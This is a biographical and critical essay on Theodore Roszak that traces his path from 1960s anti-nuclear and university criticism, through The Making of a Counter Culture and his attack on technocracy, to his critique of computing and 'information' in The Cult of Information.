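# Theodore Roszak (1933–2011): from historian of the counterculture to critic of computing

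## Education, teaching and the peace movement, 1933 to 1968

Theodore Roszak (1933–2011) was an American historian, editor and novelist who spent most of his career at a state university in Hayward, California. His best-known book, *The Making of a Counter Culture* (1969), made "counterculture" the common word for the rebellious young people of the 1960s. He was also an early critic of artificial intelligence. Ernst (2023) explains in *Theodore Roszak* that Roszak saw human thought and machine computation as quite different processes and considered it dangerous to believe them alike. He argued this in *The Cult of Information* (1986), but he came to the subject through politics and had no background in engineering. Richardson and Kramer (2025), in *The Social Critic Who Predicted Big Tech's Dark Turn*, connect his distrust of Silicon Valley with his attack in the 1960s on "technocracy", his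 term for a society, capitalist or socialist, whose rulers claim authority from technical expertise and efficiency. His complaint against experts dates back to 1961 and the nuclear arms race.

Artificial intelligence got its name in 1956, while Roszak was a graduate student. For much of his career, the field's leading programs followed rules written by people, such as "if the patient has this symptom, consider that disease". Most of the machines he criticized therefore worked quite differently from today's AI systems, which learn from very large amounts of data.

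### Childhood, degrees and posts

Roszak was born in Chicago on 15 November 1933 and grew up in a working-class Roman Catholic family. His father, a carpenter, moved the family to Los Angeles in search of work while Roszak was a child, and died at forty-seven. Patrick Smith's encyclopedia entry, *Roszak, Theodore*, says he attended public schools in Chicago, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Theodore Roszak* (2011) says he graduated from a Los Angeles high school. These could both be true if he started school before the move.

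Roszak's memories of the Church were mostly of "shame and dread", according to the historian Eugene McCarraher, who wrote about him for the magazine Commonweal in 2020. Priests made him read the Baltimore Catechism, a standard American textbook of Catholic doctrine, which he later called "a jackbooted parade of lifeless verbal formulas". He found penance humiliating and trivial. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), he found that intellectuals took unbelief for granted, and he soon concluded that no other position was respectable. Yet he still longed for something beyond, a longing he felt he had to keep to himself, and atheism came to feel like another prison. These are recollections, and McCarraher, who wants the political left to take Christianity more seriously, has his own reasons to emphasize them. They still help explain why Roszak, a critic of missiles and computers,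 wrote so much about religion.

Roszak earned his bachelor's degree in history at UCLA in 1955 and his doctorate at Princeton in 1958. His dissertation was about Thomas Cromwell, the minister who managed Henry VIII's break with Rome. McCarraher reports that Roszak never published it or returned to the topic, which weakens the case for seeing Cromwell, a formidable administrator, as the first of Roszak's technocrats.

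Roszak joined the college at Hayward in 1963 and retired in 1998, according to Locus' *Theodore Roszak (1933-2011)* (2011). Princeton Alumni Weekly's memorial notice also puts his time there at thirty-five years. The college, called California State College at Hayward in the author's note to Roszak's *The Making of a Counter Culture* (1969), is now California State University, East Bay.

Sources differ on Roszak's jobs before 1963. Smith and Ernst both put him at Stanford from 1959 to 1963, while some other summaries give 1958 as his starting year. McCarraher lists Stanford, the University of British Columbia and San Francisco State as his employers in the five years after Princeton. Ernst also places British Columbia before Hayward. GoodTherapy's *Theodore Roszak*, a thin source, describes the British Columbia and San Francisco State jobs as visiting posts but dates neither, and some summaries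 date the San Francisco State job to 1981.

A contributor's note in The Nation of 9 September 1961 identifies Roszak as a teacher of history at Stanford. If he was there continuously from 1959 to 1963, only the academic year 1958–59 remains free before Hayward, which is too short for two full-year posts elsewhere. He may have taken leave from Stanford, taught summers, or gone to one of the two places much later. Smith remarks that Roszak shunned interviews and publicity about his life and had no biographer, which may be why the dates of both posts remain unsettled.

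### Missiles and strategists

In June 1961, at twenty-seven, Roszak published an article in *The Nation*, a left-liberal weekly, criticizing university scientists and engineers who worked on two American nuclear missiles, the land-based Titan and the submarine-launched Polaris. According to McCarraher's account of the article, the scientists justified their work by appealing to the romance of scientific progress. Roszak replied that they were "prostituting to such demonic purposes the nobility of pure intellectual aspiration."

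That sentence is harsh, but in it Roszak assumes that pure inquiry is noble. He was accusing the scientists of betraying the university's traditional mission. He had not yet turned against the scientific outlook itself, as he would by the end of the decade.

Roszak contrasted the missile-builders with Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian Catholic whom the Nazi authorities executed for refusing to serve in their army. He portrayed Jägerstätter as pious, strait-laced and naïve rather than clever, a man whose neighbours remembered him as a fanatic but who recognized murder when he saw it. Roszak thought the neighbours' compliance needed explaining, rather than Jägerstätter's refusal, since they were practical people who had found reasons to go along. He saw the same practicality in the weapons laboratories. On this view, training and intelligence do not give people moral judgment, and can supply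 excuses for acting without it.

This story about a man who would not fight for Hitler does not show that deterrence fails, because an American engineer in 1961 could answer that he was building Polaris so that nobody would ever fire it. Roszak addressed deterrence directly three months later, in an article that The Nation put at the top of its September cover, just after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. He defended "unilateralism", the idea that a country should limit its own weapons without waiting for a treaty.

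He began by arguing that this was less radical than it sounded. Both powers had stopped testing for several years by separate decisions, without a treaty or inspectors. Neither had built civil defences adequate to a nuclear war, and the United States had arranged for its bombers, once in the air, not to attack without a specific order. Each of these steps made a country less ready to fight, and nobody had negotiated them.

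He then went through a proposal by Frank Bothwell of the University of Chicago, who wanted the United States to give up "counterforce", meaning missiles aimed at the enemy's missiles. If each side's safety depends on destroying the other's missiles before launch, each has reason to strike first and knows the other does too. As Roszak put it, both should have attacked five minutes ago. Bothwell proposed instead a small number of missiles that no first strike could destroy, because a country sure it could retaliate would not need to rush to launch them.

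Roszak accepted part of this argument, that deterrence does not require matching the enemy weapon for weapon. But he reasoned that once neither side can hit the other's missiles, the only targets left are cities, and the two governments gain their safety by making hostages of their own people. He thought it a strange kind of security that led a society to "shelter its weapons like rare treasures and expose its children to incineration".

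In his June article, Roszak presented Polaris as something no decent scholar would help build, but in the September article he presented it as the best available candidate for a weapon that would calm the arms race. He does not seem to have been troubled by this, perhaps because he regarded a stable deterrent as a stopgap and still wanted disarmament.

The September article also contains his first known criticism of a particular kind of expert. Herman Kahn, the best-known American nuclear strategist, had opened his book *On Thermonuclear War* by asking readers to appreciate the "narrow military aspect" of the situation. By the end, Roszak complained, Kahn was treating that aspect as the only problem worth money and serious thought. Kahn usually defended himself by saying that somebody had to think about such a war, since looking away would not prevent it. That is a fair reply to people who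 wanted him to stop, but it does not quite answer Roszak, who had just worked through the strategy of a first strike himself and objected that the calculations had displaced other concerns. He then quoted the diplomat George Kennan, who asked readers to look past the mathematics of destruction and consider how much suffering real people could bear.

Roszak also listed Lewis Mumford, the historian of cities and technology, among the intellectuals looking for alternatives to the arms race. Terence Ball's encyclopedia entry, *Roszak, Theodore (1933 – )*, describes Mumford as Roszak's mentor.

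By 1986, when *The Cult of Information* appeared, Roszak had held for two decades that universities do harm when they sell their skills to the military, and that an expert can reduce a human question to the part he knows how to calculate and then forget the rest. Neither argument was aimed at computers, and his first novel about them, *Bugs*, did not appear until 1981.

He was also an activist in a small way. In *Mea Culpa?*, Roszak (1995) recalls handing out leaflets for a San Francisco Bay area peace group in 1962. The leaflets opposed President Kennedy's call for backyard fallout shelters, a policy the group thought deceptive and futile. He writes that the public met him with "a solid wall of suspicion and hostility".

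### *Peace News* and London

In the summer of 1964, a year into his job at Hayward, Roszak took a year's leave and went to London with his wife Betty and their young daughter to edit *Peace News*, a British pacifist paper that dated from the 1930s. The paper had published Vera Brittain and Kwame Nkrumah, but McCarraher quotes a Marxist who dismissed it as a vegetarian tabloid with a Quaker emphasis.

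In the *Peace News* obituary *Theodore Roszack [sic] 1933 – 2011*, Randle, Rai and Johns (2011) write that the paper was already widening its range when Roszak arrived, and that he made an important contribution to that change, which brought in feminism, the arts and the emerging counterculture. He was therefore printing material on the new youth culture about five years before his book on it.

The peace movement disappointed Roszak, though one quotation that writers use to show this needs care. McCarraher applies Roszak's phrase "suffocating in pessimism and dismal introspection" to British pacifists. But in the longer passage that Randle and colleagues quote, Roszak is describing the American peace scene of 1963–64, which he had seen before he left the country, in the lull after the partial test-ban treaty.

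By McCarraher's account, Roszak complained that London's pacifists were nearly all middle-class intellectuals who kept away from workers, the poor and even the rest of the middle class. He thought they would stay isolated until they tied opposition to war to other social and economic questions. He was equally unhappy with the established left, which he thought talked about little besides economics. Looking back a year later, again in *The Nation*, he complained that political parties at their best discussed bread-and-butter issues, "which is the stuff man does not live alone by." He did find anarchists, some unorthodox Marxists and London's young bohemians talking about loneliness, meaningless work and the thinness of life in rich societies, concerns that continued the religious hunger of his student years in political form.

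Roszak did act on at least one social question, racial discrimination, which was widespread and still legal in Britain. Randle and colleagues name him as a founder member of a group set up to fight it. Others later built the larger Campaign Against Racial Discrimination (CARD), which grew out of a meeting with Martin Luther King when he stopped in London on his way to collect the Nobel Peace Prize. South Asian Britain's *Campaign Against Racial Discrimination (CARD)* credits the meeting to Marion Glean, a Trinidadian author and pacifist, and dates CARD's founding session to 10 January 1965, with the Grenadian doctor David Pitt as its chair. CARD then pressed the Labour government for the Race Relations Act of 1965, which outlawed discrimination in public places.

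### The Antiuniversity and *The Dissenting Academy*

For the next few years Roszak moved between Hayward and London, thinking in both places about what had gone wrong with universities. One drastic response, the Antiuniversity of London, opened on 12 February 1968 in a Shoreditch building that belonged to the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation. According to Jakobsen's *Antiuniversity of London* (2012), anyone could join for £8 a quarter plus ten shillings a course, with no entrance requirements and no degrees. More than 200 people signed up for the first quarter. They could study political theory, Black Power, poetry, experimental drugs or psychiatry with R. D. Laing, and one poet's course description promised only that he would talk to anyone who wanted to talk to him.

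Arguments about fees and the organizers' dealings with the BBC began on the opening day and soon spread to whether there should be teachers at all. By the spring the caretaker of the snack bar had moved into the building with his friends, and it was turning into a commune. Roszak remembered students who wanted to hear about "Timothy Leary, anarchist politics, and Tantric sex", and who owned little besides guitars, begging bowls and magic mushrooms.

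The safest conclusion is that Roszak taught at the Antiuniversity but other people founded it. McCarraher writes that he helped to form it in 1967. But Jakobsen lists the nine members of the committee that called the first open meeting that November, most of them psychiatrists or psychoanalysts, and Roszak is not among them. Nor is he among the planners named in History Workshop's *Remembering 1968*. Ernst writes that he taught at an experimental school in London in the later 1960s, which was very probably the Antiuniversity.

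Its founders shared his view of what universities had become. Joseph Berke, the American psychiatrist who did most to start the place, called them training schools for government, business and military bureaucracies. He concluded that universities were dead and that students and teachers must destroy and rebuild them, while Roszak wanted something more old-fashioned.

Roszak set out his criticism of universities in *The Dissenting Academy* (1968), a collection of essays he edited. Its contributors included the linguist Noam Chomsky, the historian Staughton Lynd and the sociologist Gordon Zahn. The book was partly an answer to Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California, who had praised the modern "multiversity" for the services it provided to an industrial society. Roszak asked who received those services. If it was corporations and the Pentagon, he argued, then professors had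 become "handmaidens", and the university should give up this idea of service and become "an independent source of knowledge, value, and criticism."

The charge was wider than the one he had made in 1961, when he blamed particular scientists for particular weapons. Professors now held senior posts in the government that was running the Vietnam War. As McCarraher summarizes the argument, it could not be an accident that so many academics were so close to power, and something in academic life itself must have helped to make the war respectable. A year later, in a book of his own, Chomsky asked the underlying question: why should anyone expect people whose power rests on knowledge to use it more kindly than people whose power rests on money or birth?

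Some criticism came from Roszak's own side. Crownfield (1970), reviewing a collection that included Roszak on "the complacencies of the academy", agreed that he made some useful points about universities that claimed to be non-political, but found him "too academic in his critique of academicism" and thought that he hardly touched on the university as a corporate institution. The second complaint is more serious, because a university's dependence on military money is a matter of contracts, budgets and trustees, which a professor's clear conscience does not change. From Jägerstätter onwards, Roszak had concentrated on the state of mind of the people who took part.

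## The counterculture and the critique of technocracy, 1969 to 1980

In *The Making of a Counter Culture*, Roszak turned his complaint about the state of mind of missile scientists and professors into a theory of industrial society. The book grew out of four articles that The Nation published in March and April 1968. According to Partridge's *A Beautiful Politics*, Roszak wrote the articles and much of the book during his second stay in London.

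### The word "counterculture"

The term "counterculture" predates Roszak's use of it. Partridge finds "counter-culture" in a 1951 book by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who used it once while discussing the ideologies of deviant groups. In 1960 another sociologist, J. Milton Yinger, proposed "contraculture" for groups, mainly delinquents, whose norms make sense only as a conflict with the society around them. Joseph Berke of the Antiuniversity also published an activist handbook called *Counter Culture* in 1969, and a summary of it had appeared in a London underground paper in December 1968. Roszak had used the phrase several months before that summary, in the title of his first Nation article, published on 25 March 1968.

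Roszak changed the meaning of "counterculture" by applying it to the dissenters of a whole generation, from student radicals to hippies. He claimed that they were rejecting the scientific outlook that had dominated the West since the seventeenth century. He defined a counter culture as one "so radically disaffiliated from the mainstream assumptions of our society" that many people take it for a barbarian invasion, and compared it to the early Christians in the Roman Empire, who had also looked like scruffy malcontents. He admitted that only a minority of students belonged to it and that his generalizations had many exceptions.

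### Technocracy and its opponents

Roszak argues that a technocracy's rulers justify their authority by appealing to experts, who in turn appeal to science, beyond which there is no further appeal. People accept this because they believe that human needs are technical, that specialists have already worked out nearly all of them, and that the specialists worth listening to work for the state or the corporations. They therefore assume that anyone who still objects has misunderstood something. Roszak quotes President Kennedy, who told a Yale audience in 1962 that economic policy now needed technical answers rather than political ones. Political parties still quarrel, but Roszak compares them to teams in a match and the technocracy to the umpire, whom the supporters ignore.

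In Roszak's view, technocracy did not depend on private profit. He agreed with socialists that profiteers were a plague, but he thought large companies had already begun to care more about extending their control than about earnings, and that other systems could reach the same centralized order through other incentives. His test case was Britain's National Health Service, which he admired. In a BBC documentary he watched in June 1968, specialists suggested that the service might in future certify "normal" behaviour, run a programme of "voluntary euthanasia" for unproductive old people, and decide who was genetically fit to have children. Speculation on one television programme is thin evidence about the health service, but it supports his narrower point that experts can want to manage other people's lives without making any money from it.

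The French student leader Daniel Cohn-Bendit wanted to break the experts' monopoly on knowledge by teaching workers what the experts knew in a people's university. Roszak thought this would only train more experts. He wanted a people's university to debunk expert knowledge, because he believed public respect for it kept the technocracy in place.

Roszak argued that the same respect lets a technocracy absorb its opponents. He compared the process to holding a door shut against someone pushing on it, then suddenly opening it so that the person crashes in. His main example was *Playboy* magazine. In his view, suppressing sex outright would cause resentment and real sexual freedom would ruin discipline, so the technocracy offers sex as a luxury for loyal junior executives. Rebellion could become a luxury too, as with the flannel "Mao" jacket that a London shop was selling for £28.

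A theory like this is hard to test because it can explain both the suppression of a protest, as defending the technocracy, and its acceptance, as absorbing the protest. Roszak also granted that a technocracy might well end material poverty in ways most people would find acceptable, and his remaining complaint was that they would be satisfied with too little. This makes him uncomfortably like the experts he attacks, since he too claims to know what people need better than they do.

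### Hope in the young

Roszak looked to the young partly because he had given up on their parents, whom depression, war and the anti-communist purges of the 1950s had left passive. The young were also more numerous than before, with just over half of Americans under twenty-five. More of them were together on campuses, as the college population had more than doubled since 1950, to nearly six million. Roszak thought the campus let students discover a common interest, as the factory had once done for workers. Middle-class children had grown up with permissive parents and plenty of money, then found that employers such as General Motors expected short hair and punctuality. He wrote that the bourgeoisie was now meeting its class enemy at home, in its own children.

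Roszak described these rebels as "miserably educated" and said they brought "almost nothing but healthy instincts". He thought it tragic that a society in crisis should have to rely on absolute beginners. He expected the conflict to peak around 1984, but that year Americans re-elected Ronald Reagan by a landslide.

Drugs worried Roszak most. He allowed that they might have some revolutionary potential, but Partridge quotes his contrast between the novelist Aldous Huxley, a disciplined mind experimenting with mescaline, and a fifteen-year-old sniffing glue "until his brain turns to oatmeal". That objection could pass for ordinary adult disapproval, but Roszak also had a better one. The psychologist Timothy Leary promoted LSD as "better living through chemistry", and Roszak complained that Leary meant it just as the chemical company Du Pont did. As McCarraher explains in Commonweal, Roszak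 objected to the idea that every human problem has a technological solution. Someone who takes a pill to gain wisdom has accepted the technocracy's first premise, that human needs are technical.

### The myth of objective consciousness

Roszak thought the experts' authority rested on a belief about knowledge. He had encountered this belief in the early 1960s, when he debated fallout shelters at public meetings. In a 1971 *New Scientist* interview that Partridge quotes, he said the experts would talk about the thickness of the concrete and caution anyone who brought in emotion. Roszak answered that dread and disgust at nuclear war were "the heart of the issue".

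Roszak called the belief that only detached, impersonal knowledge is real knowledge "the myth of objective consciousness". By "myth" he meant something that carries a culture's highest values, whether or not it is false. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had argued that nobody is truly objective, even in physics. Roszak left that question aside, because people can organize their lives around an ideal they never reach.

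Roszak calls the scientific outlook an "arbitrary construct", but a few pages earlier he says it would be ludicrous to put electrons and viruses on a level with centaurs. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a method that finds things that really exist is not arbitrary in the way that a choice of gods might be. He has a stronger case when he says that a reliable method for studying viruses may be a bad model for living with other people.

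Roszak describes three features of objective consciousness. One, the "alienative dichotomy", is a split between observer and observed. The observer withdraws into a small, watchful self, which Roszak calls "In-Here", and treats everything else as "Out-There", including his own body and feelings. An appendix to the book illustrates this with a British report on wartime research in which scientists put Lewisite, a poison gas, into rabbits' eyes. The report describes the swelling and pus day by day, until an eye ruptures on the twenty-eighth day, in language so technical that a reader can forget a person was watching.

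Roszak next describes the "invidious hierarchy", which ranks the observer above the observed. If the observer supplies all the meaning, then whatever he studies seems stupid and in need of management, whether it is a forest, a tribe or a voter. Roszak's appendix describes a study in which two psychiatrists interviewed nineteen prisoners awaiting execution at Sing Sing, in New York, and tabulated their psychological defences. He remarks sarcastically that Tolstoy, Dostoyevsky and Camus had written only "imaginative fiction" on such subjects. This is a little unfair to the psychiatrists, who wanted to know how condemned people usually cope, which they could not learn from a novel. But Roszak was right to notice that the table leaves out how the prisoners responded to the psychiatrists.

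Roszak expected readers to call his examples unbalanced, and he rejected the demand for balance. He thought scientists pursued whatever interested them or attracted a grant, then left the public to add up the benefits and harms. In his view, this tally could not replace moral judgment before the work began.

The last feature, the "mechanistic imperative", is the drive to make thought mechanical. People go on joking, loving and moralizing however hard they try to be detached, so they set out to build something that will always stay detached.

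### Computers in the 1969 book

Roszak calls artificial intelligence "the logical goal toward which objective consciousness moves". He gives computers only a few pages of the book, and in them he considers why people want such machines without examining how any program works. He begins with the clock, which replaced felt time with measured time, and thinks the computer will do the same to creativity, decisions and moral judgment. In his view, people invent the machine and then adopt it as the standard for themselves.

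Roszak's most interesting claim is that machines replace people without doing the work better, because "all things have been reduced to what the machine is capable of doing." He argues that if computers cannot teach as a good teacher does, people will redesign education until computers can teach it. Similarly, if computers cannot solve the problems of a city, which he sees as questions of philosophy and beauty, planners will rename the city an "urban area" and count things.

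The evidence in Roszak's appendix is uneven. The physicist Edward Teller, who wanted to teach a machine to write limericks, suggested that success might provide the first sharp definition of a joke, which is exactly the habit Roszak describes. Roszak's example from music is weaker. He says that when computers fail to write moving music, people insist that music has an "objective" side and define music by it. He had in mind the composer Lejaren Hiller, who programmed computers to compose. Hiller did say that music has an objective side, but in the passage Roszak prints, he also admits that nobody yet understands the subjective side well enough to study it precisely.

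Roszak also quotes a 1965 survey of programs that simulated human behaviour. One of them, HOMUNCULUS, simulated people who could show anger or guilt, or hold back aggression and later take it out on somebody less threatening. He feared that society would come to judge normal human conduct by such caricatures.

He also mentions translation, and predicts that people will invent a simplified language for computers that cannot handle ordinary prose. This example has dated, since computers can now translate ordinary prose. Another of his arguments does not depend on what machines can do. People play games, write poems and teach for the joy of doing it, he says, and using a machine to produce the poem misses the point of writing one. This is true, but it is no reason to forbid the machine, since people still play chess for pleasure although computers have long been able to beat them.

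### Visionary knowledge and small communities

Roszak's alternative was a kind of knowledge he called visionary, magical or sacramental. One model was the poet William Blake, who said he looked at the sun and saw a company of angels. Roszak thought this vision enlarged the person who saw it, though he did not think it was true "in any scientific sense". He proposed that truth should belong to persons rather than statements. His other model was the tribal shaman, who addresses wind and animals as "you" rather than "it".

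Roszak distinguishes good magic from bad to explain why he prefers the shaman to the expert. A shaman uses ritual to share his experience with the whole community, whereas an expert can only ask to be trusted. Yet Roszak also writes that the spirits choose the shaman and that not everyone can do what he does, while a scientific experiment should work for anyone who performs it. By his own account, then, an outsider has a better chance of checking the scientist's claims than the shaman's. Roszak knew that priests and magicians could be frauds, but his advice to judge leaders by the greatness of their personalities would not protect anyone from a charismatic fraud.

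Roszak's politics were anarchist. He thought the student left had inherited, often without realizing it, the tradition of Peter Kropotkin, who admired the mutual aid of villages and nomadic bands. He argued that sharing political power would not be enough while experts still controlled what counted as real. He wanted experiments in education and communal living that would win people over by looking happier than the alternative, but he did not propose a return to the Stone Age.

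*Where the Wasteland Ends* (1972), which Roszak wrote in London, develops the religious side of this critique. Partridge quotes Roszak describing it as an attempt to work out the political meaning of Blake's prophetic poems. Roszak says in the same passage that Blake saw "a terrifying aggression against precious human potentialities" in the steady advance of science and its machines. Roszak is referring to machinery in general and does not single out computers. McCarraher writes in *Commonweal* that Roszak traced objective consciousness to the Protestant dislike of Catholic sacraments and hoped for a "visionary commonwealth" of organic farms, cooperatives and communes.

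Roszak wrote the introduction to the American edition of *Small Is Beautiful* (1973), by the economist E. F. Schumacher. He called Schumacher "the Keynes of postindustrial society" and attacked conventional economics for treating nature as dead matter and people as calculators of their own advantage.

*Unfinished Animal* (London, 1976) is about the new therapies and religions of the 1970s. Roszak saw in them a growing agreement that people have undeveloped powers, and he regarded "the callow days of LSD and Tolkien's hobbits" as an immature stage of the search for those powers. *Person/Planet* (London, 1979) argues for a "politics of consciousness", in which people bring "body, soul, and spirit" into political dissent. It links personal and planetary needs, and so anticipates ecopsychology, his later study of how mental health depends on the natural world.

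### The critics

Early opinion of the 1969 book was divided. Alan Watts, a popular writer on Zen, praised it in the San Francisco Chronicle, though one of its chapters is partly about him. The critic Clive James thought Roszak could recognize a problem but then avoided it, and he called the book "shallow without being naïve". Another critic, Lionel Trilling, called it "the best tempered defense of the ideologized antagonism to mind". A writer in The New York Review of Books thought this description kind and not all that unfair, but was not sure which side Roszak was on. The confusion is understandable, because Roszak concedes that objective thinking is sometimes useful but then rules out any compromise between it and magical thinking.

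Leo Bersani (1970), a literary critic, accused Roszak of having very little regard for the young people he was defending. He pointed out that Roszak disliked their music and thought them badly educated, and he found Roszak's attack on objective consciousness superficial compared with the work of the philosopher Herbert Marcuse. Roszak's statement that everyone should become "a whole and integrated person" reminded Bersani of Norman Vincent Peale, the preacher of positive thinking, and he imagined millions of parents sighing with relief.

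Bersani's more serious charge, in Partisan Review (1970), was "intellectually finicky quietism". Roszak ends his book with the Taoist sage Chuang-tzu, whose wise ruler governs by doing nothing, and praises "a political end sought by no political means". Bersani replied that doing nothing might work for a man whose society had already made him its leader, but that in America someone who did nothing would be a reactionary. He preferred the activist Jerry Rubin, who had appeared before a congressional committee with painted nipples. In the same issue, another contributor objected that Rubin might be ineffectual, or even harm the radical cause, and that Bersani was judging politics as if it were literature.

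That reply weakens Bersani's alternative without strengthening Roszak's position. Roszak had said that Vietnam, racial injustice and poverty called for old-style politics, so he was not telling people to do nothing about the war. But he never explained how a change in consciousness would alter a budget or close a weapons laboratory. Partridge, who admires him as a systematic thinker, says that Roszak expected new policies and institutions to follow naturally once people saw the world differently. Partridge also finds Roszak's picture of harmonious prehistoric villages rather naïve.

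McCarraher, writing in Commonweal fifty years later, thinks that small, congenial groups could not have withstood the accumulation of capital. He also objects that Roszak's "transcendence" is too vague to hold a political movement together. Animism, karma and the Christian sacraments are very different beliefs, and Roszak never made clear how seriously he took any of them. McCarraher would prefer a Christian transcendence, but his objection does not depend on that. Because Roszak had made truth a property of persons, he gave people no way to decide between two visionaries who disagree about whether to farm a piece of land or leave it wild.

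## Computers and artificial intelligence, 1981 to 1994

Roszak first wrote about computers at length in his novel *Bugs* (1981). According to Kirkus Reviews (1981), a scientist at the National Center for Data Control in the novel admits that his supercomputer has bugs. A little girl with mystical powers imagines real insects, which appear inside the machines and chew up the wiring. Roszak later told the interviewer Judith Drake, in *The Computer Trap*, that *The Cult of Information* was in many ways the nonfiction version of this story.

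### The 1985 lecture

In April 1985 Roszak lectured at San Francisco State University on how the hippies had come to love computers. In *From Satori to Silicon Valley*, Roszak (2000) recalls that the student arranging the publicity knew where Silicon Valley was but asked him where Satori was, not realizing that it is the Zen word for enlightenment. He left the text of the lecture almost unchanged, apart from some afterthoughts he added in 2000.

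In the lecture, Roszak corrected his 1969 account of the counterculture. He had defined it by its rejection of the scientific outlook, but now said that many of the same people had been infatuated with technology since the early 1960s. The countercultural students he knew then read almost nothing but science fiction. *The Whole Earth Catalog*, which Stewart Brand started in 1968 for people setting up communes, printed a plea for family-sized organic farms one page before Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the theory of control and feedback in animals and machines.

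Roszak called the two wings of the movement Reversionaries and Technophiles. The Reversionaries thought industrialism was a disease and wanted to return to the village, the farm or the tribe. Roszak traced this hope to John Ruskin, William Morris and Kropotkin. One Reversionary, Stephen Gaskin, taught a popular class at San Francisco State and then led his followers by bus to a 1,700-acre farm in Tennessee, where they worked hard and lived on soybeans into the 1980s.

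The Technophiles expected industrial development, if pushed far enough, to solve the problems it had caused. Their hero was Buckminster Fuller, who held the patent on the geodesic dome, a shelter built from triangles. Roszak pointed out that most domes leaked, that their parts came from distant factories, and that they were not much cheaper than a prefabricated barn. He objected even more strongly to Fuller's belief that clever individuals could use what industry produced to save the world without asking anyone's permission. Roszak replied that this ignored politics, since factory owners would not give up control because of a good invention.

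Many in the counterculture hoped that advanced technology would lead back to a simpler life. Roszak thought a poem by Richard Brautigan expressed this hope perfectly. It imagines a "cybernetic forest" where deer stroll past computers, and a world where people return to nature, watched over by "machines of loving grace". A group of Bay Area programmers named their company Loving Grace Cybernetics after the poem. The company launched Community Memory, which aimed to put free terminals in places such as a San Francisco branch library and a Berkeley record shop, where anyone could post an uncensored message.

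Community Memory grew out of Resource One, whose founders came together in the spring of 1970, during the crisis over the American invasion of Cambodia. They acquired a retired computer from the Transamerica Corporation and hoped activists would use it for mailing lists and voter surveys. Roszak remarked that they behaved "as if information were what radical social change most requires", a complaint he expanded into a book the following year.

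By the later 1970s, enthusiasts were swapping technical advice at the Homebrew Computer Club, where Apple co-founder Stephen Wozniak was a regular. Lee Felsenstein, a founder of both the club and Community Memory, wanted to design computers that people could repair with scrap after industrial society collapsed. Roszak respected this idealism but thought it naive, because the rebels were planning to overthrow the technocracy with IBM terminals, AT&T telephone lines and satellites that the Pentagon had helped launch.

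Roszak predicted that corporations and security agencies would use computers to "usher in a new era of advanced surveillance and control" long before personal computers could restore democratic values. He cited LSD as a precedent because the CIA had tested hallucinogens on people in search of a means of mind control before Timothy Leary and the novelist Ken Kesey brought the drug to the public. This is a poor precedent, because the CIA's head start did not determine what LSD did once it reached the public. His better argument was that rich institutions can outspend and outwait their opponents and hire whatever experts they need. He made the forecast when few homes had a computer connected to a network, and it has aged well.

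Arthur Chandler, who had invited Roszak to give the lecture, reviewed the printed version in *The Whole Earth Review*, a quarterly that had grown out of Brand's catalog. In his *Review of Theodore Roszak’s From Satori to Silicon Valley*, he took it as an account of how international business had absorbed the ideals of hippies and hackers. Twenty years later, Fred Turner rejected that kind of story in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He grants it some truth, but argues that one wing of the counterculture had welcomed the products and ideas of military research from the start. He calls this wing the New Communalists, the tens of thousands who left for communes between 1967 and 1970. Cold-war laboratories were themselves informal places where scientists, soldiers and technicians worked side by side, and the commune members who read Wiener and Fuller found it comforting to think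 of the world as a single web of information. Brand kept introducing hippies and engineers to one another, through the catalog, then through the WELL, an online conferencing system, and later through *Wired* magazine.

Like Turner, Roszak thought the counterculture had a taste for technology from early on, but they disagree about how the story ended. Roszak believed that large-scale technology and communal values were incompatible, so the victory of one meant the defeat of the other. In Turner's account, the communards had already given up on politics in favour of technology and consciousness, so nobody had to defeat them, and they later got on well with the deregulating Republicans of the 1990s. Turner has the better evidence, since he can follow particular people from the communes to Congress and the boardroom. Roszak relies mainly on the effects of amplified rock, light shows and LSD,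 which he thought could make anything seem possible. Turner's account is also awkward for Roszak because Roszak himself had told the young in 1969 that a change of consciousness mattered more than conventional politics.

### What happened to the word "information"

*The Cult of Information* (1986) starts by discussing the word "information." Earlier in his life, Roszak told Drake, the word had meant facts and figures that answer specific questions, and nobody thought it very important. It acquired a technical meaning in 1948, when Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a mathematical theory of communication. Shannon wanted to know how much a telephone or telegraph line could carry, so he measured the information in a message by how many other messages the sender might have sent instead. If there are N possible messages, all equally likely, each one carries log₂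 N bits of information. The result of a coin toss carries one bit, and a letter picked at random from the alphabet carries about 4.7.

This measure ignores meaning, as Shannon himself said. That suits engineers, who have to be able to transmit a message whether or not it makes sense. Ten random letters carry about 47 bits, while ten letters of ordinary English carry far fewer because a reader can often guess what comes next. By this measure, a line of gibberish therefore contains more information than a proverb of the same length.

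Roszak objected to what happened when everyone else picked up the word "information". According to an unsigned reader's summary of the second edition, *The Cult of Information*, the word had meant something like a useful fact that fits into a larger context, and it came to mean anything a machine can encode. People who heard that computers handled huge amounts of information could easily take the word in its old sense and suppose the machines were full of knowledge. Oldmeadow (1992), in *Computer Technology*, a sympathetic paper on computers in education, quotes Roszak's warning that words which come to mean everything may finally mean nothing, and that their emptiness lets people fill them with glamour. Roszak's examples were "the information economy" and "the information society".

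Roszak argued that the confusion between the two meanings of "information" lasted because it brought "billions of dollars in profit and a windfall of social power" to those who encouraged it. The double meaning alone would not explain the confusion, since physicists define "work" in their own way without confusing people about its everyday meaning. Computer companies wanted to sell machines, even for uses as minor as storing recipes. They also gave universities free equipment and signed professors to joint development contracts, which Roszak thought bought off the people who should have been their critics.

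Roszak also blamed artificial intelligence researchers, returning to his 1961 complaint about scientists who worked on missiles. Publishers Weekly's very favourable review, *Cult of Information* (1986), notes his attack on the military and industrial money flowing into the field. He was angriest about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. It would have relied on computers to make instant judgments about war and peace, and he told Drake that promising this after so little performance was "almost a criminal act".

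John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, drafted a review of the book in a file dated 20 May 1986. Although he described himself as a rabid enthusiast for technological progress, capitalism and AI, he agreed that people were making exaggerated claims for personal computers and the "information society". But he denied that there was a cult, because he found no central organization or leader, only fads, advertisers and excited amateurs. He also thought that Roszak's old vision of the technocracy had been reduced to a collection of complaints.

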